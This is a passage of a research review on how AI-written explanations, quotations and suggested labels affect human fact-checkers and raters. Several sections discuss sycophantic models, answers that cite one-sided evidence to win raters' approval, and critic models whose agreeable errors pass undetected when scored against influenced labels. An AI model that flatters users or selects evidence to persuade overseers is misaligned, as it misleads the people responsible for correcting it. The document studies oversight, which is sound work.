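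Each participant judged 20 claims as true or false under one of five conditions, with 16 people per condition. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of statements that people wrote using Wikipedia and meant to fool others. Half of the claims were true. The researchers kept only claims that took at least two Wikipedia sentences to check, such as the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

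The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia passages that a search model ranked as most relevant. The third saw the claim and a ChatGPT paragraph explaining why it was true or false, and the fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and had the ten passages as input. Its single explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time, compared with 59.5% without the passages.

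| Help | Accuracy overall | Where the single explanation was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

The last two columns group the claims by the single explanation's verdict, even for people who never saw that explanation. The two approximate totals are calculated from those columns.

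Passages and explanations gave almost the same overall accuracy, but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 minute with an explanation. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance and worse than people without help, which is over-reliance. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious.

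The size of this harm is uncertain. Each person saw only four or five wrong explanations, and the drop from 49% to 35% is about 1.7 standard errors. The 19-point gap between explanations and passages on the same claims is about 2.2 standard errors.

People were 8 points more accurate with explanations than with passages when the explanations were right, and 19 points less accurate when they were wrong. By the formula for assisted accuracy, explanations help more than passages only if they are right more than about 70% of the time. Newer models' explanations are probably right that often on trivia. But if a sycophantic model were right only half the time about beliefs the user had stated, and people used its explanations as they did here, people would be right 61% of the time with explanations and about 67% with passages.

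### Why explanations save time and pass on errors

To check the Neptune claim, someone has to find text about the planet's visitors and moons, pick out the relevant sentences, compare each half of the claim with them, and combine the results. With passages, the search model finds the text and the reader does the rest, working through nearly 1,900 words. With an explanation, ChatGPT does everything after the search, and the reader gets a short paragraph with the result.

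Reading ChatGPT's explanation instead of the retrieved passages saves time, but it hides where an error entered. If ChatGPT misreads a sentence, the misreading appears in the explanation as a fact, and the reader doesn't have the original sentence to compare it with. She can check only whether the explanation is consistent with itself and with what she already knows.

When people correctly overruled a wrong explanation, the reason they gave most often was that it contradicted itself (40.7%). One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labelled the claim false, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation supported the claim. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, in which case readers would see fewer wrong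 explanations but be less likely to spot them.

People can misread retrieved passages too, but they will often make different mistakes. A wrong explanation pushes all its readers toward the same mistake, as a consistently mistaken critic does.

Retrieved passages can also be flawed, because the search model may miss relevant evidence. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence, and people who had any kind of help were less accurate on those claims. When ChatGPT was wrong, passages raised accuracy only from 49% to 54%, so their benefit was mostly that they kept people from being misled by a bad explanation.

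People shown passages and an explanation together took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read both. Si and colleagues found no significant benefit over passages alone. The combined condition has the highest total in the table, but with 16 people per condition, its lead of about 4 points could easily be chance.

People also sometimes rejected correct explanations. When they had no passages to consult, they most often did so based on personal knowledge or a guess (46.4% of these errors). One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because of a half-remembered tour of the prison. This is the experiment's closest parallel to the steak myth, though the claims were obscure and few people can have held firm beliefs about them.

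### Explanations for and against

Arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points where the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right. ChatGPT was right on 78 claims out of 100, so this means about 5 more correct judgments on the claims it got wrong and 11 fewer on those it got right. Two-sided explanations would give higher overall accuracy than single ones if the model were right less than 60% of the time. Even then, passages would do about as well, since they matched the two-sided explanations where ChatGPT was wrong and gave somewhat higher accuracy elsewhere.

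The drawback arises because readers no longer have a verdict to adopt and must decide which argument is better. They most often decided by how convincing each side sounded (41.8%), and ChatGPT could make a false side convincing by inventing facts. For a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT affirmed that ranking in the supporting paragraph and correctly put him fifth in the opposing one. A reader who saw only these two paragraphs could not tell which ranking was made up.

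In another 26.9% of cases, people noticed that both paragraphs pointed to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side even when told to, which revealed the correct answer. A more capable model might not fail. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. The models were allowed to lie, and across experiments with 3,996 Americans, the truth had no consistent advantage. However, each participant heard only one side, so the results don't show what would happen if people could compare the two.

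A rater choosing between the steak answers is already in much the same position as the participants who saw both sides, because one answer argues that searing holds in the juices and the other argues that it doesn't. Another model-written argument for each side would give her more to read but nothing to check the claims against.

### Later experiments with sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations again made people rely more on the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong, unless an explanation contradicted itself. Links to sources made people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

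People seldom opened those links. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the rate at 22–28% in *Show me the evidence* and point out that the earlier team had vetted the sources for accuracy. They suspect the benefit came partly from the sources' credibility, since so few people read them.

In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, participants could open two evidence documents beside the verdict with one click. For each claim, the 208 participants chose whether to use the verdict or ask for more research, and the verdict was deliberately wrong on half of the claims. They accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts when they had no real explanation, 39% when an explanation justified the verdict, and 32% when it described the system's uncertainty. The differences were not significant, so explanations did not clearly add to over-reliance. Easy access to the evidence may be the reason, but the experiment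 cannot confirm this because every participant had that access.

The explanations reduced checking. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one. In a pilot that asked whether each claim was true, people tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to the AI. The final results therefore concern whether people trusted the AI's verdict, and someone could rightly decline to trust a wrong verdict without knowing the truth. In 2025 Jain and colleagues also compared evidence with more directive help, but asked people to judge the facts.

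### When the answering model picks the evidence

In all but one of these experiments, a search model or the researchers chose the evidence. In the exception, by Kim and colleagues, the links came from chatbots, though the researchers had vetted them. Two systems that predate ChatGPT show what can happen when the model that writes an answer also selects the passages people use to judge it.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, copy out passages and write an answer that cited them. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its own quotations. They were asked to judge how trustworthy the sources were and whether each statement was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source. They then chose the more useful answer overall, with unsupported information as the first consideration. Each comparison took about ten minutes.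 Raters did not have to look anything up, because the researchers thought independent research would be difficult and subjective.

DeepMind's GopherCite supported each answer with a single word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply, whether the quotation was enough to show that all of the answer was true, and which of two answers they preferred. Raters had instructions to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. A rater who didn't recognise an error had to rely on the quotation.

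Raters can judge whether an answer is supported more easily and consistently than whether it is true, but a supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues measured this on commonly missed questions from TruthfulQA. Raters who saw GopherCite's quotations found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. Raters who saw the same answers without quotations, but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, found only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers therefore passed with the first group but not with the second.

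Some of these errors were odd rather than deceptive. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues also blame the format, since there may be no page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, and GopherCite would have nothing to quote in support of a true answer. GopherCite found an article debunking the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and answered that question correctly.

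Both teams also warn about one-sided quotation. A model can cite a real study and leave out several that failed to repeat its result. Nakano and colleagues add that their training rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. GopherCite's reward model could not penalise omissions either, because its input included only the quotation GopherCite had picked and not the pages it came from.

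Nakano and colleagues tested whether a question's wording affected their models' answers, using 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, worded to express doubt, neutrality or belief. Questions based on a false belief, such as "Which part of the tongue detects sweetness?", which implies that different parts detect different tastes, seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The models refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the wording had no clear effect on how often they did so.

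### Genuine quotations for a false belief

Suppose the answer that praises the steak tip also accurately quotes a restaurant's blog and an old cookbook, both of which say that a hard sear locks in the juices. A rater asked only whether the evidence supports the answer could reasonably say yes, unless she distrusts the sources.

The rater can't see how the model chose the passages. Suppose ten pages discuss the question and three repeat the myth. Two pages drawn at random would both support the myth only about 7% of the time (3/10 × 2/9). A model that looks for support for the user's belief can find two such pages every time, and the rater will see unanimous evidence. Specific details may make that evidence more persuasive. In a study by Warren and colleagues that hid the names of sources, some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. A rater could likewise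 trust a blog more because it claims a sear keeps in "30% more juice".

If the other answer corrects the user and quotes a food-science page, the rater at least learns that sources disagree. But if both answers endorse the myth, she sees no opposing evidence, and her vote rewards whichever answer documents the error better. Both teams suggest having a second model look for evidence against an answer. For the steak answer, it could search for whether searing holds in juices, rather than why it does, and show the rater what the first model left out.

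This would help a rater who doesn't know that the tip is a myth. If a rater knows but likes the warm answer, its citations might make her choice easier to defend, because she can truthfully report that its claims have support. GopherCite's rule would still require her to mark the answer as unsupported. But raters stated their preference separately, and support was only one of several considerations in that choice, so she could follow the rule and still vote for the answer.

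## Google DeepMind's comparison of nine forms of help for fact-checking

WebGPT and GopherCite picked the evidence for their own answers. A developer can instead have a separate model check the facts, and decide how much of that model's work to show the raters. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a fact-checking assistant of this kind and showed different groups of raters different parts of its output, such as search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts. All the groups judged sentences from the same set, so the study tests fairly directly which parts help raters and which mislead them.

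The assistant also rated sentences itself. It decided the ones it was confident about, and people decided the rest. The main results on the displays therefore come from sentences the assistant was unsure about, and its verdict was wrong on about two in five of them.

### The sentences and the raters

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a sample item, a user asks why some lakes are green, and Gemini's explanation is that nutrients feed algae. The rater has to judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", which is accurate. Raters saw the whole answer but judged only one sentence, because the researchers could get trustworthy labels more easily for a sentence than for an entire answer.

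Three people from a pool trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate. They dropped a sentence if any of its three labellers thought it contained nothing to check.

The raters came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the scoring counted the last three as inaccurate. Raters who said they could not tell were marked wrong. Raters without the assistant could still search the web, so the assistant had less to add than in Si and colleagues' study, where the unassisted group saw only the claim.

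### How the assistant checked a sentence

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers trained it on examples written by people who followed the same five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Copy out the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. Explain whether the quotations bear out each claim, and give each claim a verdict.
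5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

In a sample output about strawberries, the assistant checked two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that they supply a significant part of a person's daily need. It judged the second accurate because 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg and an adult needs 40 mg a day. However, another of its quotations gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams. At the bottom of that range, 100 grams would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may well still be right, but the explanation omits the range, so a rater would learn of it only by reading the quotations.

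The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, and on average about 33 runs passed an automatic format check. The assistant's verdict was the majority verdict among these runs, and its confidence was the share of them that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs found the sentence "Searing a steak seals in its juices" inaccurate, the assistant's verdict would be "inaccurate", with a confidence of 20/33, or 0.61. Since there were only two verdicts in practice, confidence could not fall below 0.5.

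Raters never saw all these runs, and most displays used only the one that a reward model scored highest among those that had reached the majority verdict.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy, so the researchers kept the assistant's verdict when confidence was above 0.62. They used the human rating for the remaining 280 sentences, or 15% of the set.

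On those 280 sentences the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. Over the whole set, the assistant did better than people. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, against 75.1% for individual unassisted raters. (The paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for majority votes on the whole set, and either figure is below the assistant's.) From these numbers we can work out that the assistant was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, so

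accuracy of the whole system = (1,638 × 0.92 + 280 × accuracy of people on their share) / 1,918.

The system reached 89.3% accuracy with unassisted majority votes, somewhat better than the assistant alone. The formula also implies that any form of help could add little, because a 10-point rise in people's accuracy on their share raises the whole system's accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

### Nine displays and an unassisted group

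For the main comparison the researchers formed ten groups with an average of 72 people, each of whom rated about 36 sentences. Nobody belonged to two groups. One group had no help, and each of the others saw one display:

- search results only, with links and short extracts
- search results and the quotations the assistant had selected
- one of six displays that varied whether raters saw the reasoning (always with its quotations), the verdicts and the confidence figure
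- two opposed cases, which the researchers call "debate", with one run that found the sentence accurate and one that found it inaccurate

Several of these displays contain no verdict, whereas Warren and colleagues showed all their participants a verdict. Every assisted group read warnings that the assistant made mistakes and that its output could mislead them.

The table gives results for the 280 sentences with low confidence. The figures marked "about" are calculated from other results in the paper.

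| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | Where the assistant's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same with a confidence figure | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
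| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

These figures are averages over individual ratings, so the 67.3% for unassisted raters is lower than the 71.3% that majority votes reached in an earlier experiment. One caption in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which matches the split by verdict. Search results with quotations therefore raised accuracy by 6 points, rather than the 4 implied by the caption.

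No other display produced a significant improvement. The result for quotations is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the researchers compared nine displays with the same unassisted group. A useless display would differ from that group by at least this much, in either direction, about 2.3% of the time. If all nine displays were useless and the comparisons were independent, at least one would reach that level about 19% of the time. Raters with quotations also did significantly better than raters who saw two opposed cases and those who saw a verdict and a confidence figure without the evidence, but not significantly better than raters with search results alone or with the full reasoning.

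### Gains and losses behind the totals

The formula for assisted accuracy reproduces the overall figures, with p, the share of sentences on which the assistant's verdict was right, at 0.605:

- no help: 0.605 × 0.713 + 0.395 × 0.615 = 0.674
- quotations: 0.605 × 0.793 + 0.395 × 0.640 = 0.733

Nearly 5 of the 6 points gained with quotations come from sentences the assistant judged correctly, and 1 comes from sentences it misjudged.

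The paper reports that raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were 69.8% accurate overall and 86% accurate where the assistant was right. By the formula, they were about 45% accurate where it was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters. The assistant's correct verdicts raised their overall accuracy by about 9 points, while its incorrect ones lowered it by about 6.5.

At these rates, reasoning and verdicts would beat quotations only if the assistant were right on more than about 74% of the sentences. The figure for Si and colleagues' explanations was about 70%, although their claims, raters and model were different. In both studies an explanation with a verdict helps when the model is usually right, but in this one the routing rule had removed most of the sentences on which it was usually right. Jain and colleagues therefore advise developers to test a form of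 help on the cases that people will receive. On sentences with higher confidence, some of the more leading displays did better than quotations, but the assistant alone did better still.

Showing raters the assistant's confidence did little to protect them from its mistakes. All 280 sentences had a confidence between 50 and 62%, and raters who saw that number had been told to read it as roughly the chance that the assistant was right. Where the assistant was wrong, they still did significantly worse than unassisted raters, even in the group that saw only a verdict and its confidence. Raters who saw the verdict alone also did worse, but not significantly so, and the difference between these two groups is too small to show that adding the number did harm.

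It is less certain that quotations avoid over-reliance than that verdicts cause harm. The assistant was wrong on only about 111 of the 280 sentences, and a loss of 5 points on those sentences would still be within the margin of error. The regression also allowed for differences between raters but not between sentences, so the results are more certain for these sentences than for new ones.

The researchers sorted the cases by the assistant's final verdict, even for raters who saw only its quotations. The assistant may have misread sound evidence in some of the cases counted as wrong, so the 64.0% does not show that people resist misleading quotations. To test that, the researchers would have had to judge the evidence separately from the verdict, or select quotations that supported the wrong verdict.

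### Why quotations may have helped more than searches or debate

All nine displays made raters slower. Raters given only search results took longest, perhaps because they had the most to read, but were barely more accurate than unassisted raters. Extra time therefore does not explain the benefit of quotations. Quotations probably helped because the assistant did the tedious work of finding the few relevant sentences among many pages and left the conclusion to the rater. The other raters could search too, but under the pressure of an hourly session they may have stopped at the first plausible page.

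The debate display, which presented opposing cases, had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored both this display and the search results. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest one. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for a given side, so they paired ordinary runs that had reached different verdicts. Such runs were easy to find for the 280 sentences, since at a confidence of 0.62 or less at least 38% of the runs had disagreed with the majority.

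Si and colleagues saw a different pattern with paired explanations, which raised accuracy when the single explanation was wrong and lowered accuracy when the single explanation was right. Their participants could not look anything up, so they had more reason to read the arguments closely. Neither experiment let the two sides respond to each other, and a debate with trained opponents might do better.

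### Paying raters to be right

The appendix reports a test of motivation in which the researchers repeated three of the conditions (no help, quotations, and reasoning with verdicts) with new raters and offered them a bonus equal to an hour's pay. To earn it, a rater had to judge at least six sentences and get at least 80% of them right.

The bonus slowed raters down but did not significantly change overall accuracy in any condition. Unassisted raters scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Raters with quotations scored 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Among raters who could earn the bonus, the advantage of quotations shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

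With the bonus, unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a difference that only just reached significance. But the bonus did nothing to stop raters from following wrong verdicts. When raters saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, their odds of answering correctly on those sentences were about a third of the odds for unassisted raters with the same bonus, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 40% rather than 67%.

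The result suggests that most raters who erred were mistaken about the facts, or at least unable to settle them in the time they were willing to spend. If many had recognised false sentences and approved them anyway, a reward worth an hour's pay should have made a clear difference. Raters who trusted a wrong verdict presumably thought following it would earn them the bonus. The test provides no evidence about raters who prefer an agreeable answer, because no one in it could gain anything by being agreeable.

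### The result for the whole system

The ten groups had produced too few ratings per sentence for majority votes to help much. The researchers therefore reran the quotation display with 264 people and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. On the 280 sentences, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. If five raters made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time, so these raters evidently shared some errors.

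When the researchers combined these votes with the assistant's confident verdicts, the system was right on 91.3% of the sentences. The assistant alone was right on 87.7%, and the system with unassisted votes on 89.3%. The researchers credit the quotations with the 2-point gain over unassisted votes, or about 38 sentences.

This comparison isn't a fair test of the quotations, because the unassisted votes came from the first experiment and the assisted ones from a later run, which let experienced raters return and had no unassisted group. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may be one reason the later raters did so well.

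### When the raters had more practice

A third wave of experiments included its own unassisted group. The researchers again invited the whole pool, and an average of 471 people took part in each of four conditions, which together covered all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences with low confidence, unassisted raters scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the main comparison and close to the 75.1% scored by the experienced raters who had used quotations.

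With majority votes, quotations no longer gave a significant benefit. The whole system reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918. Dividing the work between the assistant and people still improved results, but most of the extra gain from helping people disappeared. Other thresholds for dividing the work gave much the same result.

The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Raters with this display had scored about 69% in the main comparison, so they hardly improved between the two waves, while unassisted raters improved by about 7 points. One explanation is that raters who follow the verdict, with occasional objections, end up with about the same accuracy whatever their own skill. This may help a beginner slightly, but a better rater loses more when the verdict is wrong, because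 she would more often have been right on her own.

The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, both on their task and on similar ones for other teams. Selection could also have contributed, since people who return to a fact-checking job are probably keener or better at it than those who leave. Either way, a display that helps newcomers might not help raters whom a company has employed for months, and might even make them worse at fact-checking.

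### Routing on separate data

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked best on the same sentences they used to report the result. This makes the method look better than it is, but probably only slightly, because they fitted a single number to 1,918 sentences. In the third wave, the best thresholds for the various displays fell between 0.62 and 0.72. This suggests that the threshold doesn't depend heavily on the particular raters, but the third wave used the same sentences, so it didn't test whether the threshold would work on others.

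Two later studies that Jain led set their routing rules on one part of the data and tested them on another. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions on general knowledge, long texts and the detection of deception, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. Their best rule was right on 69.3% of the test questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four questions in 952. They acknowledge that the study had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small. On only 8.9% of the questions was the majority vote right and the AI wrong. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and it didn't help at all on the deception tests.

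*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found more room for improvement, with unassisted people right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater, even the best rule for routing items to people or the AI averaged 0.3 points below whichever was better alone. Google DeepMind's successful division of labour may therefore depend on a task where the model's confidence indicates whether it is right.

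Both studies also gave people candidate answers from the AI, and the results resemble those for verdicts. When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to difficult questions, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant. In the other study, people who saw three candidates corrected the AI's mistakes 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unassisted people. The researchers in that study recruited the groups separately and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

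Neither study tested search results and quotations without a verdict. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recommends this for future work, along with asking people for their own judgment before showing them any help. Some of the original team announced in the forum post *sampura research human ai complementarity for alignment* that they have left Google DeepMind to pursue this research at a nonprofit.

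### Confident mistakes and popular beliefs

Routing by confidence can keep a wrong verdict from reaching a rater, which matters especially for agreeable errors. Confidence here measures how consistently the assistant reaches a verdict, and the assistant can be consistently wrong. Suppose most of the pages it finds repeat the myth about searing, and 30 of 33 runs call the sentence accurate. Its confidence is 0.91, so its verdict stands and no rater sees the case, whatever help raters are given.

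Even for ordinary sentences, the published figures show that roughly three quarters of the errors left in the best version of the system were confident errors by the assistant. It made about 125 mistakes on the sentences it kept, while people with quotations made about 43 on theirs. A developer could also send people a random sample of confident cases, or every case in which the user has stated a belief, however confident the assistant is. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* likewise recommends testing evidence-only help on answers that are confidently wrong.

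The rating instructions could also lead raters to mark some popular misconceptions as accurate, because they define a recommendation or opinion as accurate if it is "reasonable and widely held". A rater can refute the factual claim "Searing seals in the juices" with a good source. But the same misconception can be phrased as a recommendation, such as "Always sear the steak first to keep it juicy". Many cooks hold this view, so a rater who followed the definition might call it accurate, and quotations from popular cookbooks would support her.

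The experiment also didn't ask raters to weigh accuracy against agreement. They judged one sentence at a time rather than choosing between two answers, and they weren't told to consider whether the user would be pleased. A sentence like "What a lovely tip for your daughter!" in Gemini's answer to the cookbook question would probably have been dropped from the set because it contains nothing to check. The results therefore apply most directly to raters who don't know that an answer is wrong. Quotations made inexperienced raters of this kind somewhat more accurate, while verdicts led them to follow the assistant.

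The design is still useful when a rater knows the facts but prefers the agreeable answer, because it collects her judgment of accuracy separately, so a developer could compare it with her preference.

If the rater labelled the praise for the steak tip inaccurate and still voted for it, people could disagree about whether her vote was a mistake. Jain and colleagues write that human preferences define a set of cases in which people are "definitionally more accurate" than an AI. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues had made the same point about human values in an earlier forum post, and a commenter objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them. Bridgers replied that the team did not mean snap judgments, and that she would rather rely on people who have had time to deliberate and a reason to think carefully. On that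 view, if the rater would agree on reflection that a cookbook should not teach a myth, her vote for the praising answer doesn't accurately reflect her preference, and the developer would need to ask her a better question.

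## Suggested labels and anchoring in two experiments of 2025

In Google DeepMind's experiment, raters who saw the assistant's verdict still had to enter their own rating. In many labelling projects, though, a model fills in the label and a person only checks it. Two experiments published in 2025 tested how such suggestions affect people's work. In one, people labelled conversations by theme, a task with several defensible answers. In the other, they checked figures from company reports, which were either right or wrong.

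### Themes in community conversations

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowd workers. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and could give an excerpt several labels or none. In a trial run without suggestions, agreement between workers was low to medium, as the researchers expected for such an interpretive task.

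One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw a list of labels that GPT-4 had suggested for each excerpt. The first of these saw the list as a line of text, the second saw the same line with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the suggested labels already highlighted among the options. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Everyone in a group saw the same suggestions for a given excerpt.

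The table gives the share of the model's suggested labels that the workers also chose. The first column is for unassisted workers, who never saw GPT-4's list.

| Workers who chose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions | Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Most workers accepted GPT-4's labels however the researchers displayed them, though the highlighted labels produced the most unanimous choices (38%).

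Workers who saw suggestions took longer, at 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for unassisted workers, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed about as many check questions as the others, but those questions used labels that nearly everyone agreed on, so only seriously inattentive workers would have failed them.

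The suggestions also changed what one would conclude about the community from the labels. Without them, workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest reason for getting vaccinated. When workers saw GPT-4's list as text, they applied it to 19, and it tied for second place. We can't tell which count is better. Unassisted workers had to keep 20 labels in mind and may have forgotten this one when it fitted. GPT-4 may also have used the label more loosely than people do.

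### Scoring a model against labels it helped to write

Developers often treat the majority label as an answer key and test models against it. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against two keys, one from the unassisted workers and one from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted key and 0.79 against the assisted one, although its labels were the same in both tests. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions.

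Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose unassisted raters agree with a model on a share a of cases, and that suggestions win them over on a share s of the rest. Then

measured agreement = a + s × (1 − a).

If a is 50% and s is 60%, measured agreement rises to 80% even though the model has not improved. The gain is largest where people and the model originally agreed least. GPT-4's score on the label "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score on a label that started at 0.81 did not rise.

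The same effect could hide a sycophantic critic model. Suppose the critic recommends the answer that praises the steak tip, and raters follow the recommendation. If the developer tests the critic against those raters' votes, its mistake counts as a success. A fair test needs votes from people who never saw the critic's recommendations. A second model may be a poor substitute for those people, since Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (0.62) better than those of unassisted people (0.44).

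### Pre-filled figures that can be proved wrong

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a sentence above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to accept the figure or flag it as wrong. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) Experts had already established the correct values. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

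The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Only the remaining seven, four wrong and three correct, counted toward accuracy. Participants judged 66 to 68% of these correctly. Someone who flagged every figure as wrong would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43%.

How many errors people caught depended on the kind of error:

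- They caught 82% of figures with a slip such as two confused digits.
- They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions.
- They caught 31% of figures that broke one of the definition rules, even though the rules were on the screen.

Participants also rejected correct figures. Only 21% accepted a correct figure for BlackBerry, because recognising it required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Assuming the four wrong figures included one wrong year, one wrong category, one slip and one broken rule, participants accepted about a third of the wrong figures and, given their overall accuracy, rejected about a third of the correct ones, mostly because of BlackBerry.

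The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore can't tell how many wrong figures people accepted because they saw them first. Someone who didn't understand the rules might have picked the same wrong figure without the suggestion.

Participants who had seen three wrong figures at the start did no better or worse on the last seven than those who had seen three right ones. The early figures did not noticeably change how people treated later ones, though people may still have anchored on each figure. Participants may have judged every table afresh, or they may have arrived with firm views about AI. Those who missed the early errors also had no reason to become more suspicious. A developer therefore can't count on a few bad suggestions at the start to make raters careful.

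### Attitudes, effort and pay

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also mistakenly flagged more correct ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference.

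The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how many suggestions are wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of wrong figures and accepts 60% of right ones, while a trusting person catches 60% and accepts 75%. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic is right 69% of the time and the trusting person 66%. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the sceptic would be right 62% of the time and the trusting person 74%. A developer who hired only sceptics might therefore lose accuracy with a reliable model, but sceptics could be the better choice on questions where users state false beliefs and the model tends to agree.

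Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they flagged a figure. They flagged fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy hardly changed. If a rating tool makes raters justify a vote only when they disagree with a suggestion, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Asking for a reason either way would remove that difference.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, much like the bonus in Google DeepMind's study. But money may matter in other settings. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with money at stake were more likely to override AI advice and were more often correct, although they were still less willing to say they didn't know than people without advice.

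### Which task is closer to rating agreeable answers

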